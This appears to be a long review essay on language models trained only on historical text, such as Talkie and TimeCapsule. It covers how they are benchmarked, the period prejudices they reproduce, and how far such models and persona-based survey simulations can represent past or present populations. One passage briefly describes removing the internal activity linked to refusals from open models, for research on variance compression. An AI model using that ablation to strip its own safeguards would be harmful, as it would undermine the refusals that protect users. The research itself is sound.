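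| Model | Filling in missing text | Writing for a given context | Knowledge and inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie, base | 39.5 | 24.9 | 44.0 |
| Talkie's web-trained twin | 18.2 | 13.6 | 34.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 10.8 | 8.8 | 38.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 8.6 | 9.5 | 37.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, fine-tuned on period books | 36.2 | 14.9 | 34.4 |

Talkie comes first in every column. Its lead over its twin is the best evidence that old text itself helps, because the two models have the same design. But Talkie's 24.9% on writing is modest, since random guessing would score between about 13% and 25%. A modern model half Talkie's size, fine-tuned on 119 books, gained most of Talkie's advantage at filling in missing text, but much less of its advantage on writing questions.

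### Scoring what models write

In the second method, the model writes its own answer. For 520 of the simpler questions, another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, compares that answer with an authentic one, both unlabeled. The model's answer passes if it is judged at least as good. Answers to the remaining 346 questions, including all those that require writing in a given context, can receive partial credit.

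To give partial credit, Claude Sonnet 5 first compares the authentic and wrong answers in pairs, choosing the one that better fits the context. The results give every answer a strength θ, much as chess ratings come from the results of games:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ_A − θ_B))

The new answer then plays the same matches. If Δ is its strength minus the average strength of the authentic answers, its score is:

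score = 1 / (1 + e^−(2.2 + bΔ))

Underwood's team estimated b from the data and chose the constant 2.2 so that an answer as strong as the average authentic one (Δ = 0) scores 0.90.

In one question, an American army engineer of 1861 has to say whether new rifled cannon will replace the large smooth-bore guns that defend the coast. Two passages from the engineer's book had strengths of 4.33 and 1.40, an average of about 2.9. GPT-4o wrote that both kinds of gun would coexist "until rifled technology matures further". Its answer had a strength of −1.65, which gave it a score of 16 out of 100. The researchers suspect that the quoted phrase lowered its score, because nobody in 1861 could be so sure which kind would prevail.

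| Model | Filling in missing text | Writing for a given context | Knowledge and inference | Average date error, years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie, tuned | 6.3 | 32.9 | 22.6 | 12.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B, tuned | 19.1 | 20.2 | 50.2 | 84.2 |
| GPT-4o | 35.0 | 26.0 | 65.0 | 79.1 |
| GPT-5.6 | 91.0 | 71.7 | 92.3 | 6.6 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 93.0 | 71.4 | 96.1 | 4.0 |

The last column comes from a separate model that estimates when a passage was written, and a positive error means the prose sounds too modern. Talkie's prose was on average about 13 years too modern for the date requested, even though Breen found that it tends to give the current year as around 1860, so its stated year is a poor guide to its style. Underwood's team points out that more books survive from the later decades, which probably makes Talkie's writing sound more like those decades.

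The gap between GPT-5.6 and Talkie on writing is large, but the scores need careful interpretation. Authentic text is set at 90 by convention, and without that adjustment an average authentic answer would have scored between 33 and 65. Six human readers also compared pairs of answers, and on the same pair they agreed with each other only two-thirds of the time. From their choices, the researchers estimate that a reader's chance of preferring the higher-scoring of two models starts at 50% and rises by 5 percentage points for every ten points between them. At that rate, a reader would prefer GPT-5.6's answer to Talkie's about 69% of the time.

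### Why Talkie leads on one score and trails on the other

The two methods measure different abilities. A model that assigns probabilities to finished answers does not have to follow instructions or plan a paragraph. Style strongly affects the result, especially for long answers. A modern model may give a wrong answer in modern English a higher probability than a right one in the English of 1870, which is why some modern models did worse than guessing. Talkie has learned period prose and avoids this mistake.

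In free writing, a model has to understand a complicated request and produce one good reply. Talkie's tuning did not prepare it well for this. It scored only 6.3 when it had to write a missing phrase or sentence, which requires following instructions closely. A reasoning model such as GPT-5.6 can work through the request before answering, and it needs only one answer that fits. It may still be bad at estimating how common that answer was at the time.

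No experiment has compared the leading models directly on both measures. OpenAI's models are closed, so Underwood's team could not score their probabilities, and GPT-5.6 might do well on that test too. The team also did not give the writing test to Talkie's web-trained twin. Talkie's low score on that test is weak evidence about the effect of training on old text, because a better-tuned vintage model might do much better. In April, Levine and colleagues were already training a larger model and estimated that they could collect more than a trillion tokens of historical text.

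Whether a vintage or a commercial model is better depends on the task. A historian who wants to know whether advice from a 1910 conduct book was already common in novels of the 1890s needs the probabilities a model assigns to the same sentence in different contexts, which a fluent imitation of a novel would not supply. *Chronologic* proposes using vintage models for this sort of experiment, but its results show that none is accurate enough yet. For a student who wants a plausible conversation, a commercial model is already the better choice.

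### The caricature that remains

GPT-6 can write prose that matches the right date but still distorts the period. Underwood's team found that the best models exaggerate the ways old prose differs from present-day norms. For example, their nineteenth-century characters say "thee" and "thou" where characters in real prose from the period would not.

Other errors are subtler. An 1888 medical textbook states that "the real cause of the flow is the ventricular stroke". A present-day model instead called the heart's contraction the "primary driver" of blood flow. All these words existed in 1888, but "primary driver" avoids the textbook's implication that there is a single cause. A historian of ideas could wrongly conclude that writers of the period were this cautious about causes.

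To test whether models use the description of the speaker, the researchers gave GPT-5.4 the right questions with the wrong descriptions. Its writing score fell from 68.0 to 54.3, and its other two scores fell by 6 and 7 points, so the model does use the description. But it kept about four-fifths of its writing score while answering as the wrong person in the wrong year, which suggests that much of that score reflects general competence and a broadly old-fashioned manner.

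Reasoning models can often recognize their own failures. When the researchers showed each model one of its weak answers beside an authentic one, it chose the authentic one 71% to 84% of the time. Underwood's team now thinks the first convincing historical chatbots may come from models that reflect on what they write, rather than from models kept ignorant of the present, which is a marked change from the earlier study. The improvement from GPT-4o's 26.0 to GPT-5.6's 71.7 in about two years supports this view, though GPT-6 Astra did no better than GPT-5.6.

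The benchmark covers only published writing in English, and about two-thirds of its questions concern the years after 1880. Modern models wrote many of the benchmark's wrong answers. The team used Claude models as judges, so it did not test any models from Anthropic, Claude's developer. An answer can score well by matching the judge's idea of the period, although human readers agreed with the automated ranking about as often as they agreed with each other.

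### Vintage models from other archives

Liu (2026), in *Lüshi-1840*, wanted to train a Classical Chinese model only on text written up to 1840, but the open collections, unlike English library books, don't give dates. Liu first assigned each book to the first dynasty named in its opening lines. This put the collected works of Liang Qichao, who died in 1929, in the sixth-century Liang dynasty. The resulting corpus had very little text from after 1644, but some of it was from as late as the twentieth century. When the model continued a list of emperors' reigns, it went past the reign current in 1840 and gave the next one, which began after the cutoff.

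For the second attempt, Liu had Claude Sonnet 5.5 date most of the books from their titles and opening characters, then deleted passages from after the 1840 cutoff. The final model has 983 million parameters and was trained on 12,262 books. Liu measured how improbable historical annals were under this model, relative to a modern model. This ratio was 1.38 times as high for events after 1840 as for events up to 1820, while the same comparison for modern general-purpose models gave about 1.00. The ratio rose gradually rather than jumping at 1840, from 0.88 for the 1770s to 1.04 for the 1820s and 1.31 for the 1850s. The court chronicles that supply much of the corpus's later material stop in 1820, so the model's knowledge thins out before its official cutoff. Liu also searched the cleaned corpus with new clues and found at least four books that seem to date from after 1840, which none of the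 tests on the model had revealed.

In *Wieszcz-XIX*, Kocur (2026) trained three small Polish models for about $104 on 3.1 billion words from 1800 to 1918, mostly from periodicals. Searching the corpus for words and dates from after 1918 produced many false alarms. Stalin was already a surname in the press of 1914, a loan from 1908 ran until 1968, and a scanning error turned 1289 into 1989. Even after Kocur removed 3,733 documents, including duplicates, up to 0.38% of the corpus may be text from after 1918.

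The largest Polish model, with 349 million parameters, lacks knowledge of later events and made up answers when prompted about them, whereas a person of 1900 would more likely have asked what the question meant. Given the start of a sentence about when the Berlin Wall fell, it supplied the year 1896 and described a building collapse that killed a crown prince. It dated Poland's entry into the European Union to 1669, treating this as a union of dynasties.

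In *TimeCapsule*, Hayk Grigorian and Hamed Yaghoobian treat such answers, including their model's description of a computer as an enlarged lung, as evidence of how Victorians connected ideas. That reading is hard to accept because the model could recall almost nothing about its own period. Small models also produce strange associations simply because they are small. To tell whether an association is Victorian or a result of the model's size, one would have to look for the same connection in Victorian texts, or at least in several models trained separately on them.

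The pair also showed two English scholars ten genuine Victorian passages and ten by the model. One scholar identified all the model's passages, while the other took four of them for genuine, including one because it was so boring. Together, they wrongly attributed 45% of their genuine passages to a machine. One rejected a Dickens passage because "brick-and-mortar" seemed too modern. Two readers are too few to establish an error rate, but their mistakes are a reason to be cautious about relying on experts' impressions to validate a simulation.

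Ranke-4B, from a team led by researchers in Zurich, is a family of 4-billion-parameter models designed for comparisons over time and trained on 80 billion tokens. A project summary on daily.dev lists cutoffs of 1913, 1929, 1933, 1939 and 1946. A historian could ask the 1929 and 1933 models the same question and compare the answers, though any difference would also reflect which texts each model was trained on. In *History LLMs*, Göttlich, Loibner and Voth state that such models reproduce a period's beliefs and uncertainties more reliably than prompted modern models. Their article gives no figures for this, and *Chronologic* did not include Ranke-4B.

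### Whether to remove period prejudice

Models trained on old text also reproduce its prejudices. *Kirekesztő, rasszista és szexista lett a levéltári anyagokon betanított mesterséges intelligencia* (2026), an article in the Hungarian history magazine Múlt-kor, covers an analysis of Talkie by Jacob Polay, Chloë Farr and Jessica Jack. They found serious methodological and historical distortions, and the headline calls the model exclusionary, racist and sexist.

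Developers of a commercial assistant would train such output away. Grigorian and Yaghoobian argue that doing the same to a historical model would make it useless for studying racism and empire. They compared how closely TimeCapsule and a modern model associate certain words. In TimeCapsule, "progress" lay close to "dominion", "conquest" and "missionary", while in the modern model it lay close to "improvement" and "invention". A historian who wants to know how Victorians came to see conquest as progress needs TimeCapsule's associations, which tuning for politeness might erase. Kocur likewise argues that suppressing prejudice would reduce the Polish models' value for research.

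They are right that such tuning would falsify the simulation. A model of 1880 whose simulated colonial officials all believed in racial equality would be as anachronistic as one whose officials knew about airplanes. But leaving the prejudice in does not make a model's output good evidence. When Kocur prompted the largest Polish model with a period phrase about "the Jewish question" in Galicia, it produced a passage in the style of a demographic report, with invented statistics. The passage put the number of foreign Jews at 700,000, then a few lines later gave 82,000 for the whole province. The hostile genre is authentic, but a historian could not cite anything in the passage. Breen argues more generally that a vintage model can suggest new ways to approach the sources but cannot replace them.

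The amount of prejudice matters too. Kocur collected 2,577 continuations of neutral prompts from the same model, of which 320 (12.4%) mentioned a national, ethnic or religious group. Kocur read 32 of those 320 and judged three prejudiced, which would be about 1% of all the continuations. With only three cases, the true figure could easily be two or three times higher or several times lower. One would need the same count for genuine articles to know whether the model is as prejudiced as the Polish press was. Automating the count is risky, because when five modern language models judged a similar set of passages, the highest rate was 6.3 times the lowest.

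The developers also disagree about access. Talkie is open to the public with a warning that its replies may offend. Kocur advises against offering the Polish models as a public chatbot without a filter and a clear explanation, and TypewriterLM's developers plan to add safeguards to future releases. A filter between the public and the model doesn't change the model, so researchers can still study it unfiltered. Levine and colleagues also published Talkie's base model, which was trained without Claude's judgments. It is harder to use than the chat version but better for studying the prejudices of the period.

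## What can surviving text show about what a past population thought?

If a model can write like a Victorian, prejudices included, researchers might give it a questionnaire and treat the answers as Victorian opinion. *Large Language Models based on historical text could offer informative tools* (Varnum, Baumard and colleagues, 2024) similarly proposes that models trained on historical texts could supply simulated participants from past societies, since psychologists can only study living people.

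Researchers might use language models that simulate past people to compare how cooperative Vikings, ancient Romans and early modern Japanese were in economic games, where players decide how to share money, or to study what medieval Europeans thought about gender roles. The Prairie Institute's *Simulating the Dead*, a call for a doctoral student, suggests that such models could also be used to measure authoritarianism, concern for purity and belief in free will. In an interview for Scientific American's *Could AI Ghosts of Ancient Civilizations Help Us Connect with Bygone Cultures?*, Michael Varnum notes that surveys around the world find that men and women differ in how many sexual partners they would like. If simulated people from a thousand years ago differed in the same way, he would be more confident that the difference is part of human nature.

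Varnum is optimistic partly because present-day models resemble the Western populations that wrote much of their training text, so a model trained on another culture's texts should resemble that culture. Varnum also points out that present-day models predict the results of survey experiments well. But those experiments measure changes in opinion, and the question about Vikings is how cooperative they were to begin with.

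Popular Science's *This AI thinks it's the 1800s* quotes the proposal's acknowledgment that surviving texts are "likely not representative samples" of the people of a period, because elites wrote most of them. Some periods also left too little text. Surviving classical Latin literature runs to millions of words, a tiny fraction of what Talkie was trained on. Researchers can instead fine-tune a modern model on old books, as the developers of MonadGPT did with 11,000 early modern texts, but the result still contains modern knowledge. Varnum expects the first studies to go back only 100 or 150 years.

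### Three kinds of claim

In *What Do Historical Language Models Model?* (2026), the French computational linguist Thierry Poibeau argues that historical language models represent the structure of surviving archives rather than simulate past minds or populations. That structure depends on who could write, which genres people wrote in and what later generations kept. More text would not answer this objection. Poibeau proposes a "validity ladder" to show which conclusions a model can support, with three rungs: textual, discursive and population-level claims.

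A textual claim is about the documents. A discursive claim is about how people of the time discussed a subject in writing, and a population-level claim is about what people believed, including those who wrote nothing. The table gives an example of each, about married women's paid work in the United States around 1930.

| Kind of claim | Example | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Textual | Surviving newspapers of the 1920s mention working wives more often in complaints than in praise | A count in the newspapers |
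| Discursive | Writers who opposed wives' employment usually argued that it took jobs from men | Texts by many kinds of author, with attention to who could speak publicly |
| Population-level | Most American adults disapproved of it | Answers from a sample of adults, including those who never published a word |

For the first claim, a vintage model is a quick but imprecise index to its training text, and anyone with the newspapers can check the claim. The third claim can also be checked in this case, because Gallup asked Americans in 1936 about wives who took jobs although their husbands could support them, and about four in five disapproved. A vintage model might give the same answer, but without the poll, that answer would be evidence only that disapproval was common in print, not that it was common in the population. Inferring the third claim from the second requires assuming that people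 who left no text thought like those who did, or that someone can correct for the difference.

Discursive claims can also be tested, though less easily. Data & Society's *Can We Run Experiments on History with AI?* (2026) describes a literary scholar who had a present-day model write opening chapters for prize-worthy novels. The chapters were close to real shortlisted books on a computed map of style and theme, but telling the model that the year was 2005 or 2015 made little difference. A harder test would be whether novels simulated across a whole decade change as the real novels of that decade did.

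### From a population to a training set

The first people missing from surviving text are those who could not write. Couples who married in nineteenth-century England and Wales signed a register, and anyone unable to sign made a mark instead. In 1841, according to the Registrar General's returns, 33% of grooms and 49% of brides made a mark, or about 41% of all newlyweds. An even larger share could not have written a letter, which takes more skill than signing a name. TimeCapsule, the Victorian model, was trained on books and papers from this society.

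Suppose a historian knew the opinion of every newlywed who signed, and 60% of them favored some reform. Since 59% of newlyweds signed, those supporters would make up about 35% of all newlyweds (0.59 × 60%). Total support could then be anywhere from 35%, if none of the 41% who made a mark agreed, to 76%, if all of them did. More text from the people who signed would not narrow that range.

Literacy matters less for Talkie. By 1930, the US census classed only about 4% of people aged ten and over as illiterate. But few of the others ever published anything, and those who did published very unequal amounts. An opinion's share of the surviving text is roughly:

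share in text = Σ(n × w × s) / Σ(n × w)

An opinion's share of the surviving text depends on each group's share of the population, the number of surviving words per member, and the share of members who held the opinion. Suppose a tenth of the population produced nine tenths of the surviving words, and 60% of that tenth held the opinion, compared with 20% of everyone else. The opinion's share of the text is then 0.9 × 60% + 0.1 × 20% = 56%, although only 24% of the population held it.

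People could not always print what they thought. From 1873, the Comstock Act made it a crime to send information about contraception through the US mail, so American books and magazines of the following decades are a poor guide to what couples thought about it.

People who wrote nothing still appear in surviving text because magistrates, missionaries and novelists described them. A model told to answer as a farm laborer may repeat those descriptions, much as GPT-4 gave an outsider's idea of a person with impaired vision when told to answer as one.

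Some of what people wrote has disappeared. In 1922, a fire at the Public Record Office in Dublin destroyed centuries of Irish wills and court records. Other societies wrote little to begin with. Most of the sagas about Vikings come from Christian Iceland in the thirteenth century, well after the Viking Age, so a model trained on them would learn how later Icelanders imagined their ancestors.

Libraries then have to scan the texts that survive. Göttlich and colleagues, who train historical models, cite Ahmad's warning that archives, digitization and AI development all favor some countries and languages over others. A model built from the scanned texts risks reproducing colonial hierarchies.

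Varnum suggests two corrections for the bias toward elites and calls both imperfect. The first is to adjust the model or weight its answers using what psychologists know about how social class affects people today. In the formula above, this means guessing the missing values of s from the known ones. It assumes that class shaped attitudes in the past as it does now, the sort of assumption historical psychologists want to test. The second is to compare the model's answers with independent historical evidence, which is sounder but depends on what evidence exists.

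### Evidence to check a model against

National opinion polls based on samples began only in the 1930s, and Gallup started in 1935. Most vintage models have training cutoffs before then, but historians could compare answers from the 1939 and 1946 versions of Ranke-4B with polls from the same years. Newspapers printed Gallup's results, however, so the developers would have to remove those articles from the training text to make the test fair.

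Early polls are also flawed. In 1936, the *Literary Digest* collected more than two million replies to a postal poll and predicted that Alf Landon would beat Franklin D. Roosevelt, who won with about 61% of the vote. The magazine had drawn many of its addresses from telephone directories and car registrations, and Roosevelt's supporters were less likely to reply. The poll's size did not make up for these biases, and a large archive may have the same problem. Gallup did better with far fewer people, but its interviewers chose whom to approach within quotas designed to represent voters. Its early samples therefore contained too few women, Black Americans and poor people.

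Voting records go further back and cover many people who never published. Referendums are the most useful because voters answer a single question. The men of New York State rejected votes for women in 1915 and approved them in 1917, so a model with a cutoff between the two referendums could be tested on whether its simulated New Yorkers come close to the second result. Teams from Mannheim and Zurich already list forecasting elections among the aims of their historical models. But the women of New York could not vote in either referendum, and ballots don't record voters' reasons.

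Diaries give their writers' reasons and are less guarded than print, but the people who kept them had education and time, and a diary that was later published may already be in the training text. In *Time Machine Experiments*, Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) suggest that developers continue training a vintage model on one person's writings up to a certain date, then test how well it predicts that person's later writings, which were kept out of training. Success would show that the model had learned something about that writer, but not about the writer's neighbors.

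Wills come from a wider range of people than books do, though mostly from those with property. Göttlich and colleagues describe a study by Cummins and Noble that uses language models to extract religious language from British wills written between 1300 and 1850, to separate sincere faith from convention. They also describe one by Ash and Xue that classifies proverbs to measure values such as the work ethic. Both studies use a model to help read evidence left by real people, so the model does not have to invent any. The evidence is still indirect, and indirect measures can be unreliable. *Using portraits to quantify the changes of generalized social trust* repeated an earlier attempt to trace trust through faces in European paintings and confirmed only one of the earlier results, in only one of its own studies.

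Court records sometimes preserve the words of people who could not write, though an official usually chose the questions and wrote down the answers. *From Archives to Algorithms* (Skarpelis, 2026) draws on the historian Carlo Ginzburg's work on Inquisition records. These records show the inquisitor's ideas much more clearly than the defendant's, but another view of the world can emerge in the contradictions and hesitations.

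Skarpelis's example is a Nazi party trial from the early 1940s. The party wanted to expel the racial psychologist Ludwig Ferdinand Clauss for employing Margarete Landé, whom the law classed as Jewish. Clauss could have pleaded ignorance, but he instead argued that Landé's experience of both Jewish and non-Jewish life gave her insights that an "Aryan" researcher could not have. The file records a dispute within Nazi racial science over an assumption that the regime would not question openly. A model trained on the regime's publications would probably not produce that argument, because those publications were meant to hide such disputes.

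These sources can show that a model's answers about voters, diarists or defendants are wrong, but they can't confirm its answers for a whole population.

### What talking with Talkie does to living people

Yakura and colleagues used a vintage model in a way that avoids this problem, because they studied living people. Many people believe that morals have declined. Psychologists call this an illusion because, in surveys repeated over several decades, people's ratings of the morality around them have stayed about the same. The researchers wanted to know whether contact with a model trained on no text from after 1930 would weaken the belief.

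They randomly assigned 240 adults in the United States and Britain to Talkie (121 people) or to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 (119). Before and after the session, participants rated from 1 to 7 how much people today, 20 years ago and 100 years ago valued being kind, honest, nice and good. The score is the rating for today minus the rating for 100 years ago, so it is negative for anyone who sees a decline.

After a short conversation with their model, the participants played a guessing game. They saw the start of a sentence, such as one about a married woman who takes a job although her husband can support the household, and predicted whether the model would call this good or bad and why. Each person got four topics from a pool of 12, with up to three attempts per topic and a score after each attempt. They then talked with the model again.

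| Model | Score before | Score after | Rating of people 100 years ago, before | Rating after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie | −0.80 | 0.07 | 5.49 | 4.66 |
| GPT-5.5 | −0.61 | −0.54 | 5.54 | 5.39 |

The group that talked with Talkie no longer saw a decline. Their opinion of people today hardly changed, so nearly all of the shift came from a lower opinion of the past. Participants were randomly assigned to a model, so the experiment is good evidence that talking with Talkie caused the difference.

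The drop in participants' ratings is not evidence of what people believed in 1930. Participants would probably have lowered their ratings just as much if Talkie's opinions had been harsher than those of any real American of the time, because they had no way of knowing. Yakura and colleagues warn against treating such a model as a person sampled from a historical population. They regard its answers as an extension of what people wrote and archives preserved, so they don't claim to have estimated the effect of meeting someone from 1930.

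The result also does not show that participants ended up with a more accurate view. The surveys behind the "illusion" do not go back 100 years, so nobody knows what the right rating would be. The researchers also picked 12 contested topics for the game, including interracial marriage, contraception and spanking, which have little to do with kindness or honesty. The two models gave opposing answers on ten of them. In conversation, participants often asked Talkie about women's rights, race and homosexuality. Someone who is told that interracial marriages fail may conclude that people in the past were worse in general, and the researchers accept that this could explain part of the effect.

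The two groups differed in more than their model's knowledge cutoff. Talkie is also smaller than the other model and writes differently, and its group knew they were talking with a historical model. Yakura and colleagues suggest repeating the study with Talkie's web-trained twin. They measured the effect only minutes after the session, so it may not last.

A side check compared Talkie's opinions with old polls. Eight of the 12 topics came from Gallup questions, and Talkie agreed with the majority on five of those eight. Random guessing would do at least that well 36% of the time. Most of the mismatch could be due to the polls' dates, since some are from as late as the 1960s, when opinion may have changed. The questions about working wives and birth control are from 1936, close enough to Talkie's cutoff to be a fairer test, but two questions are far too few to support a conclusion.

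The check also covered only which side Talkie's answer supported, and a population is rarely all on one side. The researchers had drawn 25 answers per topic and kept one, usually from the majority. Talkie's answers were split on euthanasia and spanking, so participants saw less disagreement than even the model's answers contained.

### Whether historians are in the same position

Defenders of historical models can reply that all knowledge of past beliefs comes from partial archives. Historians of the Middle Ages study peasants' beliefs through documents that peasants did not write. Varnum makes a similar point about psychology, where researchers already infer past attitudes from divorce records, crime figures or the words in old books. A biased model might be no worse than these methods.

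Göttlich and colleagues add that vintage models can avoid the hindsight that handicaps historians. Someone studying the Munich Agreement of 1938 cannot forget the war and the Holocaust that followed, but a model can be trained only on text written before those events. The researchers hope that such models will extend measurements of attitudes to periods before surveys existed.

*Provocations from the Humanities for Generative AI Research* (2025) claims that generative AI can never be representative, but no archive is representative either, and historians still learn from archives. Bias alone therefore doesn't make a source worthless, but this doesn't show that a model's answer deserves the same trust as a historian's inference. A historian who writes about peasants can name the documents, ask who wrote them and why, and give less weight to a landlord's complaints. Other historians can then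 dispute each step. A model has combined millions of documents into one set of parameters, and its answer comes without a list of the ones that shaped it.

Developers could recover some of this information by experiment. *The Third Ambition* (Neuman and Coleman, 2026) includes ablation studies among the methods that language models offer social science. In these studies, researchers remove something from a model and observe what changes. Developers of a vintage model might train one version on the full corpus and another without newspapers, or without books by clergymen, and give both the same questionnaire. If the answers barely differed, a historian could worry less about that part of the selection. The test still could not show what people who left no writing thought.

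Skarpelis also points out that a trial record, however distorted, is a trace of something that happened between particular people. When a witness contradicts an earlier statement, a historian can ask what the witness feared or believed, whereas Talkie's contradictions come from its training text, its tuning or the random choice of words.

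## Can the failures be repaired?

Most attempts to make simulated answers more faithful give the model more information about real people. The least demanding methods need only a population's mix of traits such as age and income, while others need long interviews or the results of thousands of survey questions. More human data generally brings larger gains. But fixing one failure often leaves others in place, and some methods make a sample look more realistic only by adding random variation.

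### Life stories written by a model

*Virtual Personas for Language Models via an Anthology of Backstories* (Moon, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2024) replaced the usual short persona with a life story, or backstory. The researchers prompted base models with "Tell me about yourself" and collected about 10,000 answers. In one, the narrator is in their 60s, grew up poor in the backwoods, and remembers a mother who spent the narrator's allowance on roses when the family needed bread and milk.

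A backstory may not mention education or income, so the researchers had the model answer demographic questions as each narrator several times to estimate the probability of each trait. They scored each backstory against each real survey respondent by multiplying the probabilities of that respondent's traits. If a narrator has a 70% chance of being over 50 and a 60% chance of being a woman, the score for a woman over 50 is 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42. In the more accurate version, the researchers matched each respondent with the highest-scoring backstory and added a list of the respondent's real demographic traits. The method therefore needs no information about anyone's opinions.

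The gains were small. This table shows the average earth mover's distance between Llama 3 70B's answers and the human answers on three Pew surveys. The last column gives the distance between two random halves of the real sample.

| Survey | Short biography | Matched backstory | Real people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biomedical and food issues, 2016 | 0.254 | 0.227 | 0.057 |
| Politics, 2021 | 0.348 | 0.313 | 0.091 |
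| AI and human enhancement, 2021 | 0.296 | 0.288 | 0.081 |

With a second model, Mixtral 8x22B, short biographies did better than these backstories on two of the three surveys. The abstract reports an improvement of up to 18%, but that figure corresponds to a comparison with backstories assigned at random. It therefore shows the benefit of matching backstories, rather than their advantage over short personas.

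Kang, Moon and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Binding of Language Model Virtual Personas*, made the stories longer by having base models answer interview questions. A second, tuned model filtered out any answer that contradicted an earlier one or contained junk such as web code. They used the resulting 40,000 or so backstories to simulate how American partisans see each other. In the real survey, Democrats' and Republicans' ratings of Democrats differed by 1.63 points. Mixtral's simulated partisans differed by 0.55 with short biographies, 0.71 with the earlier backstories and 1.26 with the longer ones. With Llama 3.1 70B, even the longer backstories produced less than half the real difference. These base models understated partisan hostility, whereas the tuned ChatGPT that Bisbee and colleagues tested exaggerated it.

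The dissertation *User Simulation via Language Models* (Kang, 2026) argues that many reported failures come from telling an assistant to play a role, and that base models are the right tool. This fits the evidence that tuning narrows a model's answers, but the base models in these tests still missed by a wide margin.

### Individuality or noise

Real people's opinions on unrelated issues are only loosely correlated, so someone's view of climate policy is a poor guide to their view of veterans' health care. Bang, Kim and Min (2026), in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, found that simulated Americans' opinions on unrelated issues were 1.6 to 4.6 times as strongly correlated as those of real Americans. Giving the simulated people backstories weakened these correlations, which looks like an improvement.

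The researchers then checked whether each persona would give the same answers twice. With Qwen3.8-27B, personas with backstories were only 33% to 59% as consistent as real people. When real respondents took one of the surveys again ten days later, 8.1% of their answers moved to the other side of the scale, compared with 15% to 18% for personas with backstories or other common remedies. Much of the personas' apparent individuality was therefore noise. When the researchers forced the personas to answer consistently, the improvement in the correlations disappeared. They used tuned models, so base models may do better on this test.

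Bang and colleagues' remedy gives each persona a lasting set of quirks, made up of a random level of interest in politics, random value priorities, and a few issues on which it is more liberal or conservative than others with similar politics. Personas with little interest in politics get more of these exceptions. The software then makes each persona's likeliest answers even more likely, so that it answers more consistently, and adjusts the totals to match published results for Democrats, Republicans and independents. With Qwen, only 7.4% of answers switched sides when questions were repeated. When the researchers compared methods at 90% of human consistency, the error in the correlations was 1.65 for theirs and 2.15 for the best alternative. Two samples of real people differed by 1.10 on the same measure.

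The method worked less well with GPT-6.1 Sol, the most rigid of the three models tested. For that model, a plain instruction to avoid following the party line gave more accurate correlations after the same adjustment. The quirks are invented, so they cannot help predict a particular person's answers. The adjustment also requires published totals for the questions being simulated, so the method cannot be used to find out what the public thinks about them. A researcher who has those totals but not the individual records could use it to create realistic practice data.

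### Personas built from measured values

Abels and colleagues started from real people's values instead of invented ones. They sampled World Values Survey respondents from a country and turned each person's answers to the questions behind the Inglehart–Welzel map into short descriptions. A model then answered other survey questions as each person, and the researchers averaged the results for the country.

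This gave more accurate averages than a country label or a demographic persona for most combinations of 12 models and ten countries, with the largest gains in countries such as Ghana. Written descriptions of a person's values also worked better than the raw survey answers. Adding nationality to a persona that already included these descriptions made only a modest difference. Country had dominated the small models' answers in Wang's study, perhaps because those personas contained little else relevant to the questions.

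The simulated answers still varied too little. A common fix is to raise the temperature, which makes unlikely answers more likely, but this also tends to pull the average toward the middle of the scale. Abels and colleagues therefore added a second adjustment that restores the average:

new probability of answer r ∝ (old probability)^(1/T) × exp(β × r)

T is the temperature, and software finds the β that keeps the average unchanged. Suppose a model gives the answers 1 to 5 probabilities of 2%, 8%, 20%, 50% and 20%, so the average is 3.78. Setting T = 2 alone lowers the average to 3.51. Adding a β of about 0.21 brings it back to 3.78, and the probabilities become 4%, 10%, 19%, 38% and 29%. The standard deviation rises from 0.92 to 1.09.

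The researchers chose the temperature for each question using people's answers to the other questions, which brought the spread of the model's answers much closer to the human spread. But if the original average is wrong, the adjustment only spreads answers more realistically around the wrong value. The study tested country averages and spread, not predictions for individuals. Because the descriptions and the test questions came from the same well-known survey, the method may work less well on a questionnaire discussed less often in the models' training data.

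### Predicting the rest of a survey in Taiwan

A harder test is to give a model some of a person's answers and have it predict that person's answers on other subjects. Ku, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran this test in *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer*, using a telephone survey conducted after Taiwan's January 2024 elections. For each of about 600 respondents, three open models received five demographic facts and the person's answers to 28 questions, then predicted the answers to 14 others. The prompt also listed how the whole population had answered, so the models did not have to guess overall opinion.

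The researchers compared the models with a random forest, a standard statistical method that combines many decision trees. They trained it on the answers that about 960 other respondents gave to the same questions. The last column shows the standard deviation of the predictions divided by that of the real answers.

| Method | Exact matches | Relative spread |
|---|---|---|
| Most common answer for everyone | 46.6% | 0 |
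| Gemma 3 27B | 47.6% | 0.67 |
| gpt-oss 120B | 51.3% | 0.85 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 52.1% | 0.84 |
| Random forest | 58.3% | 0.72 |

The best language model therefore performed about halfway between the simplest guess and the random forest. It did so without seeing any other respondents' answers, so it would be useful where no such answers exist. The models did worst on the question of whether Taiwan should move toward independence or unification with China, which used an 11-point scale. On average, they matched the exact answer 23% of the time, compared with 56% for the random forest.

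The random forest's predictions also varied too little, even though it had no internet text or instruction tuning to distort them. Variance compression can come from the task itself, because a model that always makes its best guess gives the same answer for everyone with the same profile. If 60% of them say yes, guessing yes for everyone is right 60% of the time. Drawing answers at random in the right proportions would restore the variety, but only 52% would then be right (0.6² + 0.4²).

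Ku and colleagues conclude that compression is partly a feature of predicting people from limited information. That is true of methods that make a best guess for each person, but a simulation can instead draw answers according to their probabilities, so compression is not inevitable in language models. The models' wider spread is not necessarily an advantage over the random forest, because wrong answers also add variety. On the independence question, gpt-oss's answers varied 1.24 times as much as people's, but only 28% of them were right.

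To test whether safety training causes the compression, the team also removed the part of each model's internal activity most closely linked to refusing requests. The relative spread rose from 0.85 to 0.90 in gpt-oss but fell from 0.67 to 0.45 in Gemma, so a tendency to refuse doesn't explain compression in general. The experiment is weak evidence about tuning as a whole, because the edit left the rest of the tuning in place.

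Simulations improve when the model receives more of each person's answers. In *Can Open-Weight Large Language Models (LLMs) Simulate Human Survey Populations?* (Lee and Wang, 2026), Llama 3.1 70B received a person's answers to one psychological questionnaire and filled in another as that person. The simulated scores correlated with the real ones at about 0.20 on average, and at 0.42 when the model received answers to 14 questionnaires. But these gains may not carry over to a newer model. Of three Llama releases that Lee and Wang compared, the newest did worst on two of their three main measures.

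### Two-hour interviews with 1,052 Americans

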